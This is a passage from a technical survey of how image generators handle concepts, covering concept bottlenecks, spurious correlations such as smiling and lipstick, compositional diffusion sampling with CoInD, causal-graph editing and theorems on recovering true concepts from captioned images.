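Removing parts of the GAN's design gives some idea of what each contributes. Steerability fell from 25.6% to 19.9% without the orthogonality loss and to 11.0% without the concept loss. Without the unnamed part, it fell to 16.5% and the FID rose to 44.1. If the unnamed part mainly leaked concept information, removing it should have raised steerability. However, the named lists then also had to encode the hair, pose and background, and the poor images may have confused the classifiers. The generator clearly needs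 the unnamed part, but we don't know how much of the information about the smile passes through it.

### Switching on a smile

Suppose the generator has drawn an unsmiling woman with glasses and brown hair in front of a brick wall, and the user switches on "smiling". If the variable is causally meaningful, the corners of her mouth rise, her cheeks lift, the skin around her eyes creases, and her lips may part. CelebA's labels for an open mouth and high cheekbones could reasonably change too, since smiling affects the mouth and cheeks. Her sex, age, skin tone, hair, glasses and lipstick should stay the same, as should the angle of her head, the light and the wall.

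For "smiling", the steerability score measures only whether a smile was added. The GAN with the concept layer scored 25.8%. A generator could get that score by adding a smile to 258 of 1,000 faces and changing nothing else. A generator that had learned to associate smiling with lipstick, because smiling people wear it more often in the training images, could add the same 258 smiles, put lipstick on 200 of those faces, and get the same score.

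Ismail and colleagues report no measurements of changes in the other concepts. Their sample images often look well preserved, but they are selected examples. They could have tested this with little extra work, because they had already trained classifiers for all 40 CelebA attributes. Running every classifier before and after switching each concept would give a table with 40 rows and 40 columns. The diagonal would hold the success rates, and large values elsewhere would indicate effects on other concepts, either real or spurious.

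### Adding concepts to a finished generator

Few people who want to steer a large generator can afford to train one from scratch. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents methods for adding concepts to generators that are already trained. These methods need no real images because they use images produced by the generator.

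The *concept-bottleneck autoencoder* is a small pair of networks placed between two layers of the frozen generator. Its encoder turns the activations at that point into concept scores and an unnamed part, and its decoder turns these back into activations, from which the rest of the generator draws the image. Training has three aims:

- *Reconstruction:* if nobody changes a concept, the rebuilt activations and the resulting image should match the originals.
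- *Concept alignment:* the concept scores should match the labels that another model gives to the generated image. These are called *pseudo-labels* because no person has checked them.
- *Steering:* after a concept is switched, the labelling model should find the new value in the new image.

The steering loss corrects a weakness in the earlier design. In the example with (1, 0) and (0, −1), it would penalize the decoder for producing an unsmiling face, so the decoder would have to learn to follow the switch. The loss does not similarly protect unlabeled features, such as the brick wall, when the switch changes.

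The *concept controller* is simpler still and has no bottleneck. It trains only a detector Ω that detects concepts in the generator's activations z. To steer the generator, it searches for a change δ that moves the detector's output to the desired concepts. *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) describes this procedure and applies it to molecules.

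A search that keeps δ small can add lipstick when the goal is only to add a smile, even if the generator has separate controls for the two features. Suppose one number in z controls the smile, another controls lipstick, and the detector, trained on faces where the two often occur together, scores smiling as 0.8 · smile + 0.6 · lipstick. The smallest change that raises the score by 1 adds 0.8 to the smile and 0.6 to the lipstick, a step of length 1. Changing the smile alone would take a larger step of 1.25.

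On CelebA, its higher-quality version CelebA-HQ and the bird photographs, Kulkarni and colleagues report that steering improved by an average of about 25% over earlier work, and that training was 4 to 15 times faster. The faster training makes the approach practical for generators that someone else has trained. The steering result again measures success on the target concept, so it doesn't show that the rest of the face stays the same.

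### Labels that carry correlations

Pseudo-labels remove most of the human work, but a concept variable trained on them inherits the labelling model's mistakes. If that model tends to label faces with lipstick as "smiling", the encoder learns to do the same. The steering loss can reinforce the mistake, because adding lipstick to a face can then lower that loss. CLIP is often used to produce these labels, although it makes errors on facial attributes such as beards.

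A test may miss the problem if it relies on a model similar to the one that labelled the concepts. In a later paper, *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) used one version of CLIP to label concepts for training and a larger version to score how interpretable the resulting variables were. The larger model is more accurate, but the two could easily share associations because both learned from captioned images in the same way.

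Errors in human labels can also carry over into a generator's images. Ismail and colleagues showed this by adding 1,000 images of cups with water in them to their training data, all labelled "empty", and by swapping the labels of two painters, Thomas Kinkade and Vincent van Gogh. Switching on "empty" then produced cups that weren't empty, and switching on either painter produced the other's style. They argue that the concept layer makes such errors easier to trace because a user can compare its scores with the picture. That works when the mistake is easy to see. They also checked whether concept accuracy rose during training. This exposed random labels, but it would miss the cup and painter errors because a network can learn labels that are consistently wrong.

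Some labels have no direct visual meaning. Carballo-Castro, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Interpretable Capabilities with Concept-Enhanced Diffusion and Prototype Networks*, gave concept labels directly to a diffusion model, without a bottleneck. In their animal dataset, "fish" means that an animal eats fish. When they requested "fish" but not "black", the model drew fish-eating animals of other colours. A diet is invisible in most photographs, so the model could follow the "fish" label only by drawing features that correlate with it.

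### Successors and side effects

The later method from Kulkarni and colleagues combines named concepts with a sparse autoencoder. They first examined 65,536 features learned from CLIP's image encoder, measuring how well each one matched a named concept and whether turning it up made a vision-language model name that concept. About 39% of the features scored above average on the first measure and 44% on the second, but only 18.8% did on both. The overlap would be about 17% if the two measures were unrelated, so how well a feature matched a concept barely predicted the effect of turning it up.

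Researchers removed the weakest features and added variables for concepts that the remaining features didn't cover. When they used the revised set to steer UnCLIP, a generator that makes new images from an existing one, the average steering score rose by about 2%. Neither version of the test could reveal unwanted changes, because neither had a scene to preserve. One set every other feature to zero, and the other started from a blank white image.

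The score could reward a spurious correlation because it measured how closely the steered image resembled the 16 images that activated the feature most strongly. If all 16 images for a "cow" feature showed pasture, an image of a cow on grass would probably score higher than an equally good image of a cow on sand.

*CoCo-Bot* (2025) removes the unnamed side channel and sends everything through named concepts to make edits predictable. This closes one route for leakage. But no facial attribute describes a brick wall in the background, so the wall must either vary by chance or become attached to one of the named concepts. If it becomes attached, switching on a smile could change the wall, and removing the side channel would have made that side effect more likely.

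Other researchers already use these methods in work where such side effects would matter. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a concept layer to examine how a decision would change if one concept were different. *Interpretable but Fragile* (2026) uses a concept-bottleneck autoencoder with 15 bird concepts to test classifiers on controlled changes to images. If switching a bird's wing colour also alters the branch behind it, either change could explain a classifier's new answer.

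## Does it help to tell a generator how its concepts are related?

A concept bottleneck gives a generator a list of concepts but doesn't specify how they are related. If smiling and lipstick often occur together in the training images, for example, the design doesn't specify whether switching on one should change the other. Researchers can add a training term that penalizes the generator for linking concepts they believe are independent, or provide a causal graph if they believe one concept causes another. Both methods can help, but neither tests whether the researchers' beliefs are correct.

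### Digits in the wrong colours

*COIND* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) introduces CoInD, a training method for independent concepts. The workshop version, *Spurious Correlations in Diffusion Models and How to Fix Them* (2025), presents it as a remedy for spurious correlations.

Their causal graph of the world has no arrows between concepts. Each concept varies independently of the others and determines its own part of the image. For example, a handwritten digit determines the strokes, and a colour determines their hue. Their graph of the training data adds a hidden confounder, such as selective image collection, that makes some concepts occur together.

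They tested this on handwritten digits in ten colours, using three training sets:

- With *uniform* support, all 100 combinations of digit and colour are equally common.
- With *non-uniform* support, all combinations occur, but each digit has two favoured colours. Each of these makes up about 25% of the digit's pictures, and each of the other eight colours about 6%.
- With *partial* support, each digit occurs only in its favoured colours, so the model sees just 19 of the 100 combinations.

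Each of the three sets contains every digit and every colour. In these terms, the thousand photographs of cows and camels have non-uniform support, and deleting the cows on sand would make the support partial.

### Combining two requests

There are two ways to ask such a model for a green 4. In *joint sampling*, the model receives "4" and "green" together, as it would in an ordinary prompt. In *composed sampling*, it makes a separate prediction for each and the program adds them up:

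ε̂(∅) + [ε̂(4) − ε̂(∅)] + [ε̂(green) − ε̂(∅)]

As before, ε̂(∅) is the prediction for an empty prompt. Each bracket is the difference one prompt makes to that prediction, so the formula is classifier-free guidance with two prompts, each at a guidance scale of 1. Researchers usually write the formula in terms of *scores*. A score is the direction in which a small change would make a noisy picture more probable, and it equals the predicted noise, negated and rescaled.

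Composed sampling can do things that a single prompt does badly. A user can request a picture without an attribute by subtracting its bracket instead of adding it, and can make the attribute stronger or weaker by multiplying the bracket by a number.

The formula depends on an assumption about what a picture reveals:

p(4, green | x) = p(4 | x) · p(green | x)

In words, once the picture x is known, learning the digit gives no further information about the colour. By Bayes' rule, p(x | 4, green) is then proportional to p(x | 4) · p(x | green) / p(x). Taking the logarithm and then the gradient gives the sum above.

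Gaudi and colleagues measured success with a *conformity score*, the share of generated pictures in which a separate classifier finds every requested attribute. They also used the diffusion model as a classifier to estimate both sides of the assumption. They measured the gap between the two sides with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when they are identical. This divergence cannot normally exceed 1 bit, so the published values must be on some other scale and are useful only for comparing models. The table shows the results of ordinary training. For partial support, the conformity scores cover only the combinations missing from the training data.

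| Measure | Uniform support | Non-uniform support | Partial support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint sampling (%) | 99.98 | 99.98 | 33.14 |
| Composed sampling (%) | 98.15 | 86.10 | 7.40 |
| Divergence | 0.16 | 0.30 | 2.75 |

Gaudi and colleagues conclude that diffusion models struggle with combinations of attributes even when they have seen every combination, but this is true only of composed sampling. When the model was asked jointly for a green 4, it almost never failed with either uniform or non-uniform data, so the correlation in the non-uniform data wasn't strong enough to override the prompt. Joint sampling broke down only when combinations were missing from the training data.

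### Why the sum goes wrong

Gaudi and colleagues trace the failures to what the network learns about each attribute on its own. In the thousand photographs, the distribution of cow pictures is a weighted average over the two kinds of ground:

p(x | cow) = Σ p(x | cow, ground) · P(ground | cow)

Training sets the weight for pasture at P(pasture | cow) = 0.9. If animal and ground were independent, as they are in the graph of the world, the weight would be P(pasture) = 0.5, which is also its value under do(cow). The network's separate prediction for "cow" therefore already contains the confounding.

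The correlation would do no harm in a finished picture. The animal and the ground are both visible, so the assumption behind the formula holds however strong the correlation is. The problem arises early in generation, when noise hides most of the picture. If noise hides everything, the chance that the picture shows a cow on sand is 5%, but multiplying the separate chances of a cow and sand gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. At that stage, the request for a cow pulls the picture towards green ground, and the request for sand pulls it towards the shape of a camel.

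*Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2025) explains a more basic problem caused by missing combinations. The formula multiplies two probabilities, so the product is zero wherever either is zero. If the training data has no cows on sand, every picture of a cow on sand has zero probability under "cow", and the exact formula can never produce one.

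Bradley and colleagues showed this with models trained on pictures of a single object at a known position. When they combined several positions using the formula, the result often contained no objects. The formula worked for several objects when they replaced ε̂(∅) with the prediction for an empty scene. Each bracket then changed only the pixels around its own object, so the requests did not interfere.

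Their explanation also implies that two concepts can be statistically independent and still combine badly. In another test, yellow objects combined successfully with blue, cyan and magenta ones but not with green, red, brown or grey ones. Yellow objects differed from the grey background mainly in the blue colour channel, and only the blue, cyan and magenta objects had values in that channel close to the background's.

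### A penalty for dependence

CoInD changes the training so that the joint prediction and the sum agree. Gaudi and colleagues start from the distance between the true distribution of pictures for a combination and the one the formula produces. They use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. By the triangle inequality, a detour cannot be shorter than the direct route:

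distance(true, composed) ≤ distance(true, joint) + distance(joint, composed)

An earlier theorem bounds each distance on the right by a constant times the square root of the average squared difference between the scores. That average is the ordinary training loss for the distance from the true distribution to the joint one, and a new loss for the distance from the joint distribution to the composed one. The new loss is zero only if the model satisfies the independence assumption.

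With many attributes, the new loss would require a separate prediction for each. CoInD instead picks two attributes i and j at random at every training step and computes

L(independence) = ‖ε̂(cᵢ) + ε̂(cⱼ) − ε̂(cᵢ, cⱼ) − ε̂(∅)‖²

It multiplies this penalty by a weight λ and adds it to the ordinary loss. If λ is too large, the model can satisfy the penalty by ignoring the prompt, because the four terms cancel when all the predictions are the same. Gaudi and colleagues suggest choosing λ so that the two losses have a similar influence.

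The penalty can help with missing combinations because it forces the effects of different attributes to add up. If they do so for all the combinations in the data, the missing one follows by arithmetic:

ε̂(cow, sand) = ε̂(cow, pasture) + ε̂(camel, sand) − ε̂(camel, pasture)

Gaudi and colleagues show this with clusters of points on a plane, where one attribute sets the horizontal position and the other the vertical. The training data has clusters at (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Ordinary composition puts the new points between two of the known clusters. The arithmetic gives (1, −1) + (−1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (1, 1), where the missing cluster belongs. Training with the penalty also avoids the objection about zero probabilities, because the network no longer exactly reproduces the separate distributions in its training data.

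This arithmetic suits colours and digits because a colour changes every digit in much the same way. It probably suits faces less well, because smiling and gender both affect the shape of the mouth and cheeks.

### Does the penalty work?

Composed sampling improved from 86.10% to 99.95% on the non-uniform digits. The next table gives conformity scores in percent for combinations that were missing from training. "Shapes" is Shapes3D, a collection of computer-drawn rooms with six labelled attributes, such as floor colour and object size. The faces are from CelebA, and the missing combination is a smiling man.

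| Missing combinations | Joint, ordinary | Joint, CoInD | Composed, ordinary | Composed, CoInD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 33.14 | 68.82 | 7.40 | 52.38 |
| Shapes | 95.88 | 99.57 | 51.56 | 91.10 |
| Faces, model trained from scratch | 2.51 | 8.63 | 10.55 | 8.79 |
| Faces, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 56.57 | 58.57 | 14.19 | 49.15 |

CoInD greatly improved composed sampling on three of the four tests, but for most users the relevant comparison is with an ordinary joint request. On shapes, the ordinary model was right 95.88% of the time when it received all six attributes together, compared with 91.10% for CoInD's composed sampling. Ordinary joint requests also did better with Stable Diffusion. The penalty improved joint sampling in every row and doubled the score for the digits. Someone who wants an unusual combination may therefore get the best results by training with the penalty and then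 writing a normal prompt.

The average for digits combines very different results: CoInD drew some missing combinations correctly more than 90% of the time and others almost never. The derivation also doesn't fully explain the gains. A version of the loss that kept the square roots, as the theory requires, scored 23.44% on the missing digit combinations in composed sampling, less than half the score of the simplified version.

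Gaudi and colleagues tested which colours models produce when the request doesn't specify one. They trained models on the non-uniform digits, asked for a 4 and measured the variety of colours using entropy, which would be 3.32 bits if all ten colours were equally common. CoInD scored 2.63 bits and the ordinary model 1.71. The 4s in the training data, with two colours at 25% and eight at about 6%, have an entropy of 3 bits, so both models exaggerated the correlation in their data, though CoInD did so less. Gaudi and colleagues credit CoInD with breaking the link between digit and colour, but a model that had done so would have scored above 3 bits.

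### Smiling men

The CelebA results are much weaker than the paper's description of them. Gaudi and colleagues write that CoInD outperforms the alternatives in both accuracy and realism, and by more than four times in joint sampling. In their table, joint sampling improves from 2.51% to 8.63%, or 3.4 times. In composed sampling, CoInD comes last with 8.79%, against 10.55% for the ordinary model and 24.20% for LACE, an older approach that trains a separate model for each attribute.

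CoInD's images were more realistic. Their Fréchet inception distance from real photographs of smiling men was 43.76 in composed sampling, compared with 95.41 for the ordinary model and 80.40 for LACE. However, a realistic image of an unsmiling man could also improve this measure, even though the request was for a smiling one. The smile classifier also misclassified 7.9% of real faces, so some of the successes behind a score of 8.79% may be classification errors.

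In these tests, every model failed to draw a smiling man at least 75% of the time. Park and colleagues' model eventually learned a combination of gender and smiling that was missing from its training data, so longer training or a different design might have helped.

The sample images show a clearer benefit. When Gaudi and colleagues increased the strength of the smile, the ordinary model also added long hair and earrings, because it had learned about smiling faces only from women. The men CoInD generated kept their masculine features. These are selected examples, but they show the kind of side effect that success rates for smiling would not measure.

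The experiment with Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned the model on CelebA without the smiling men. Composing "photo of a smiling celebrity" with "photo of a male celebrity" then succeeded 14.19% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 49.15% after CoInD. The model had already seen smiling men in its original training on web images, which probably explains why the plain prompt "photo of a smiling male celebrity" worked more than half the time even without CoInD. The test is therefore better evidence that the penalty makes separate prompts easier to combine than that it helps a model generate a combination missing from its training data.

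CoInD needs a fixed list of concepts, images labelled with them, and further training for each new value. It also needs the concepts to be independent in the world, and Gaudi and colleagues exclude concepts that cause one another. Gender and mustaches would break this condition. A model that reduced the penalty to zero would put mustaches on women as often as on men when the prompt said only "a woman" or "a man".

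### When one concept causes another

A *structural causal model* describes concepts that influence each other. It gives every concept zᵢ an equation,

zᵢ = fᵢ(direct causes of zᵢ, uᵢ),

where uᵢ stands for everything else that affects that concept. An intervention replaces one of these equations with a fixed value and leaves the rest alone.

*From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) surveys generators built around causal models. It distinguishes methods that start from labelled concepts from those that must first discover the concepts in the images. Most of the methods that start from labelled concepts need the researcher to supply a causal graph.

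Three early systems put the equations in different places. CausalGAN generates labels by following the supplied graph, then draws a face to match them. It can sample faces under an intervention but has no built-in way to start from a particular photograph. Deep structural causal models, introduced in 2020, can infer the values of uᵢ from an image, so they can be used to ask how that image would have looked if one concept had been different. CausalVAE, from 2021, puts the causal equations between the encoder and decoder of a variational autoencoder, so the concepts it extracts from an image can influence each other before it generates a new image.

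To answer such a counterfactual question about a single image, a model goes through three steps, called *abduction*, *action* and *prediction*. Suppose a photograph shows a man of 40 whose hair is 35% grey, and the model contains the equation

greyness = (age − 20)/80 + u.

1. *Abduction* finds the u that fits this man. The equation predicts 20/80, or 25%, for his age, so u is 10 percentage points. He is greyer than most men of 40. The model also works out the random noise from which it would have drawn this photograph, which accounts for his features and the background.
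2. *Action* sets his age to 60.
3. *Prediction* recalculates everything that depends on age, keeping u the same. His greyness becomes 40/80 plus 10 points, or 60%. The generator then redraws the picture from the same noise with the new age and hair.

Keeping u shows how this man would look at 60, whereas drawing a new u would show what 60-year-olds look like in general, with hair that is 50% grey on average. If a user sets the hair to 60% grey and leaves the age alone, the man stays 40, because the arrow runs from age to hair.

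When the causal graph is correct, this procedure addresses the problem of an edit to one concept changing others that don't depend on it. For example, if animal and ground have a common cause but no arrow between them, replacing a cow with a camel leaves the ground at its original value. The generator receives that value explicitly, so the user doesn't have to name the grass in both prompts.

### Adding a graph to Stable Diffusion

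*Causal-Adapter* (2025) applies this procedure to a text-to-image model without retraining it. The researchers supply a causal graph and images labelled with its concepts, and the system learns an equation for each concept like the one for grey hair. It converts each concept's value into something like an extra word in the prompt. A smaller, trainable copy of the denoising network processes these values and adjusts the original network's activations. For abduction, a deterministic sampler runs backwards from the photograph to the noise.

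Giving the generator correct concept values wasn't enough to keep the concepts separate. The simplest version of *Causal-Adapter* added the values directly to the noisy image, but the concepts affected overlapping parts of the picture, and editing one changed others. The researchers then moved the values into the prompt and added a contrastive loss that pulls together the tokens for the same concept in different images and pushes apart those for different concepts. De Felice and colleagues' classifiers had a similar weakness, because a correct graph doesn't control how the rest of the network links the concept values to pixels.

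The researchers report large improvements over earlier methods in realism and in reaching the requested value. On CelebA, the Fréchet inception distance fell by up to 81%. Their measure of minimality, which penalizes changes beyond what the edit requires, improved by at most 4%, on brain scans. Of these measures, minimality comes closest to measuring spurious side effects, so the causal benefit looks much smaller than the gain in image quality.

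The method can be useful where experts know the graph and a prompt cannot express the edit. For example, a doctor might want to see how a patient's brain scan would look with slightly larger fluid-filled ventricles. The researchers found that prompts alone could not control such continuous quantities.

### Asking a vision-language model for the graph

An arbitrary photograph doesn't come with a list of concepts or a graph of how they are related. Komanduri and Wu (2026), in *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling*, get both from Qwen3-VL, a model that takes images and text and produces text. They prompt it for five high-level concepts in the picture, two or three more that changing those would affect, and any causally plausible arrows between them. The model then proposes three interventions and lists the other concepts that should change under each. For example, if an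 intervention makes a rainy scene sunny, wet hair should become dry.

Stable Diffusion XL makes the edit. Komanduri and Wu first recover the noise behind the original photograph. At each denoising step, they then combine the prediction for the edited concept with a correction for every concept it affects:

ε̂(edit) + Σ s · M · [ε̂(effect) − ε̂(∅)]

The number s sets the strength of each correction. The mask M limits the correction to the part of the picture where that concept appears. The program finds this part from the connections between words and image regions inside the generator. A correction for "dry hair" should therefore change the hair but not the face.

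They tested the method on 75 celebrity portraits and 75 everyday photographs. A vision-language model checked each edited picture against a list of the expected values. The method's average success score was 0.81, compared with 0.77 and 0.71 for two standard ways of editing a photograph with a new prompt. Its edits also stayed closer to the originals, scoring 0.19 on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference where lower is better, compared with 0.48 and 0.21 for the other two.

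The graph's contribution is unclear because the method adapts an existing editor that already uses masks, and Komanduri and Wu did not test that editor without the graph. The masks alone could account for the smaller changes to the rest of the picture.

The test also assumes that the proposed graph is correct, because the checklist comes from it. If the vision-language model produced a graph in which cows cause grass, replacing a cow with a camel would put "sandy ground" on the checklist, and an edit that changed the grass to sand would count as a success. Komanduri and Wu did not compare the graphs with known causal structures. They rely on a conjecture that such models learn causal facts from human writing, which is plausible for wet hair and rain. But these models are also trained on captioned images, and the same correlations could influence the arrows in their graphs.

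### Arrows that come from the dataset

Learning the graph from labelled images carries a similar risk. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) explains face classifiers by generating counterfactual faces. Its graph for CelebA came from a program that tests labels for statistical dependence and uses a language model to choose the direction of each arrow. The resulting graph included an arrow from gender to smiling.

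Bjøru and colleagues warn that the arrow from gender to smiling may not be causal. Gender might affect smiling indirectly, through social expectations that lead women to smile more, or the two might be linked only because of how the photographs were selected. They kept the arrow because of the social explanation. Age and gender are also correlated in the data, but they judged that link to be a product of selection and made the two independent in the graph.

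Gaudi and colleagues made the opposite choice and assumed that gender and smiling are independent when they trained CoInD on the same face dataset, CelebA. Neither group could determine from CelebA alone which choice was right, because both explanations fit the labels.

Telling a generator how its concepts are related can affect individual results. Bjøru and colleagues asked whether a classifier that judged a particular woman to be young would call her old if she were old. When they changed only her age, the classifier still called the new picture young, so a model with independent concepts gives a probability of zero that she would be called old. Their causal model also allows ageing to cause grey hair or glasses, either of which was enough to change the classifier's answer, and this raised the probability to 12.1%. Averaged over everyone the classifier had called young, the two models gave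 similar probabilities, 97.2% for the causal model and 96.6% for independent concepts.

Even a correct graph may not determine the answer to a counterfactual question, because different equations can fit the same graph and data. Bjøru and colleagues therefore also calculated the range of possible answers, which for this woman was 12.1% to 13.8%. Even a range this narrow can be wrong if the graph is incorrect.

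The thousand photographs show how large an error a wrong arrow can cause. Suppose a researcher draws an arrow from animal to ground and fits its equation to the table. Under that model, 90% of scenes would have pasture if the animal were a cow, and 10% if it were a camel. Now take a photograph of a cow on pasture and set the animal to "camel". At most 10% of all scenes would have pasture with either animal, which is one in nine of those that have it with a cow. The model must therefore change the grass to sand with a probability between 89% and 100%. If location determines both the animal and the ground, the correct probability is zero.

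## When can the true concepts be recovered from captioned images alone?

The methods described so far rely on concepts that a person or another model has already named and labelled, but most images on the web come with only a caption. If two different sets of concepts would produce the same captioned images, no training method can tell from the data which set is correct. Concepts are *identifiable* when the data rule out every alternative, apart from harmless differences such as the order of the variables.

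### Two hidden variables and a rotation

Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that images alone are not enough to recover the true concepts. If several independent hidden variables generate the images, infinitely many other sets of independent variables would generate the same images, and each variable in those sets can be a mixture of all the true ones.

Two variables are enough to show why. Let z₁ be the size of the animal in a picture and z₂ the greenness of the ground. Suppose they vary independently and each follows a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two other variables:

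u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

This turns the axes by 45 degrees. Each new variable has a variance of ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so for bell curves like these they are independent. u₁ and u₂ therefore have the same distribution as z₁ and z₂. A generator built on u₁ and u₂ can turn the axes back before drawing and produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. But raising u₁ by 1 makes the animal bigger and the ground greener, each by 0.71. Any other angle would fit the pictures just as well.

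Moran and Aragam describe the same problem in factor analysis, a statistical method that explains many measurements by a few hidden factors. One remedy is to assume that the factors are independent but don't follow bell curves, because a rotation would then change their distribution. Another is to find "anchor features", measurements that depend on only one factor. Both remedies are for linear models, but image generators are highly nonlinear. A flexible network could stretch each variable into a bell curve, rotate the result and stretch it back without changing their distribution. Moran and Aragam conclude that researchers must either restrict the form of the model or obtain richer data, and captions are one source of richer data.

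### What a picture and its caption share

A picture and its caption are two views of one scene, but each also has private details, such as the picture's lighting and the caption's grammar. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2023) proves that contrastive training, the kind used for CLIP, can separate what the two views share from what is private to each, even if the shared and private parts are correlated.

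The guarantee covers the shared variables only as a *block*. Together, the learned numbers carry the same information as the true shared variables, but each number may mix several of them. If the captions name both the animal and the ground, both belong to the block, so the rotation can mix them. *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026) extends the result to more than two views. With pictures, captions and sound, for example, it would separate what all three share from what only two share, provided private variables never influence shared ones.

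In theory, this already solves the problem of backgrounds that captions never mention. Such a background is private to the picture, so an encoder that matches every picture to its caption perfectly must ignore it. But the theorem describes an ideal encoder trained on unlimited data. Real CLIP models do not ignore the background, as their difficulty with polar bears on grass showed.

A generator also has to draw the ground, and the theorem gives no guarantee about the private variables. Take the thousand photographs, with captions that name only the animal, and suppose a model has recovered "cow" perfectly. Its other variable could be "pasture", but it could also be "usual ground for this animal":

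| | Cow, pasture (450) | Cow, sand (50) | Camel, pasture (50) | Camel, sand (450) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cow" | on | on | off | off |
| "pasture" | on | off | on | off |
| "usual ground" | on | off | off | on |

Either choice reproduces all the photographs, but they behave differently when someone edits a picture. If a user turns a cow on grass into a camel, the grass stays when "pasture" is held fixed but turns to sand when "usual ground" is held fixed. A method that selects for independent variables would end up with "usual ground", because it is on for 90% of both cows and camels, whereas "pasture" is on for 90% of cows and only 10% of camels. Every edit to the animal would then change the ground too.

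### From blocks to single concepts

Clean edits need a stronger guarantee, *component-wise identifiability*. Each learned variable ẑᵢ must match exactly one true variable:

ẑᵢ = hᵢ(z_π(i))

Here π is a reordering of the variables, and hᵢ is an invertible function that may rescale one variable but cannot mix in another. "Usual ground" fails this test because its value depends on both the animal and the ground.

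In *Learning Vision and Language Concepts for Controllable Image Generation*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) claim a guarantee that the true concepts in both captions and pictures can be recovered from captioned images alone. Their theory underlies an image generator called ConceptAligner. The theory requires diverse data and sparse links between words and visual concepts, according to *Create and edit images like a smart artist* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the university where some of them work.

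Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, give a related theorem with these main conditions:

- *Invertibility:* two different settings of the concepts and the remaining random details never produce the same picture. Tall grass that hides a cow's hooves would violate this.
- *Sufficient variability:* a word that influences n visual concepts must take at least n + 1 values, and these must affect the concepts in sufficiently different ways.
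- *Sparse connections:* for every visual concept, there must be a set of words that have only that concept in common.

The learned model must also use no more links than the true one, and the probabilities must vary smoothly.

Let v be the visual concepts that a word d influences, and let w(v, d) be the gradient of log p(v | d), which describes how quickly the probability changes as each concept changes. The variability condition requires the n differences w(v, dₖ) − w(v, d₀) to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. If the visual concepts follow bell curves with variance 1, each difference is the shift in their average values when the word changes from d₀ to dₖ. Suppose the word "duck" can mean no duck, a mallard or a shoveler, and that it influences the bill and the wings. The condition holds if a shoveler differs from a mallard more in its bill than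 in its wings. It fails if every kind of duck changes both in the same proportion, because the shifts then all point the same way.

The proof starts from the blocks of visual concepts that different words influence and looks at where they overlap. Take three words and three visual concepts:

| Word | Visual concepts it influences |
|---|---|
| duck | bill, wings |
| platypus | bill, fur |
| bat | wings, fur |

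Variation in "duck" reveals two numbers that together describe the bill and wings, though each number may mix the two. Variation in "platypus" does the same for the bill and fur. The bill is the only thing both pairs of numbers describe, so the model can isolate it. The overlap between "duck" and "bat" isolates the wings, and the overlap between "platypus" and "bat" isolates the fur. If no caption mentioned bats, the model could still recover the bill, but no overlap would contain only the wings or only the fur. Once the model has recovered these concepts, it can use them in place of the words to help recover finer details, level by level.

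Limiting the number of links also rules out "usual ground" if the captions name both the animal and the ground. With a variable for "pasture", the animal word affects one variable and the ground word affects the other, so the model needs two links. With "usual ground", replacing "cow" with "camel" in "a cow on pasture" changes both variables, so the model needs a third link.

Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning by Analogy*, reach component-wise identifiability without the condition on overlaps. They assume instead that the concepts at each level are independent once the level above is known, and they require more variation, with 2n + 1 values instead of n + 1. The rotated variables from earlier, u₁ and u₂, show how this helps. Suppose size and greenness both have a variance of 1 in pictures captioned "farm", but greenness has a variance of 4 in pictures captioned "countryside".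 The covariance of u₁ and u₂ in the countryside pictures is then (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent, which rules them out. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independence within each level may be too restrictive.

### Which way do the arrows run?

The two papers by Kong and colleagues draw the causal arrows between a concept and its parts in opposite directions. In *Learning by Analogy*, "peacock" causes its beak and tail. In *Beyond the Black Box*, the parts cause the whole, so wheels, a frame and handlebars make a bicycle only if they fit together properly. The whole acts as a selection rule that allows only certain arrangements of parts. This explains how the parts can depend on one another without a separate arrow between every pair.

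Both theories are meant for captioned images, and each assumes a causal direction to prove its result. The theorems therefore cannot show which direction is correct, even when they guarantee that the recovered variables are correct. This matters for interventions because, if wheels cause "bicycle", setting "bicycle" from outside should not create wheels. The generator in *Beyond the Black Box* does create them, because it samples the parts from their ordinary conditional distribution given the whole.

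Ordinary conditional distributions also contain the spurious correlations. Recovering the concepts makes it possible to change the animal without changing the ground, but it doesn't change how often a given animal and ground appear together when the prompt doesn't specify the ground.

### Knights and horses

*Beyond the Black Box* illustrates the main limit with knights and horses. If the two always appear together, a model learns them as one concept, and Kong and colleagues say that separating them requires data in which they sometimes appear apart. This example fails their conditions because every word that goes with armour also goes with hooves, so no set of words has only the armour in common. The model could draw mounted knights perfectly and still have no variable for removing the horse. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025), which recovers concepts by comparing classes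 of observations, likewise requires the classes to be diverse enough.

In the example of the thousand photographs, whether the concepts can be recovered depends heavily on the captions and the exceptions. The theorem is about continuous concepts, but similar reasoning applies to the yes-or-no concepts in this example.

| Training data | Can animal and ground be separated? |
|---|---|
| All photographs, captions name only the animal | No guarantee |
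| All photographs, captions name both | Yes |
| Captions name both, all 100 exceptions removed | No |
| Captions name both, only the 50 cows on sand removed | Yes, but the look of a cow on sand remains open |

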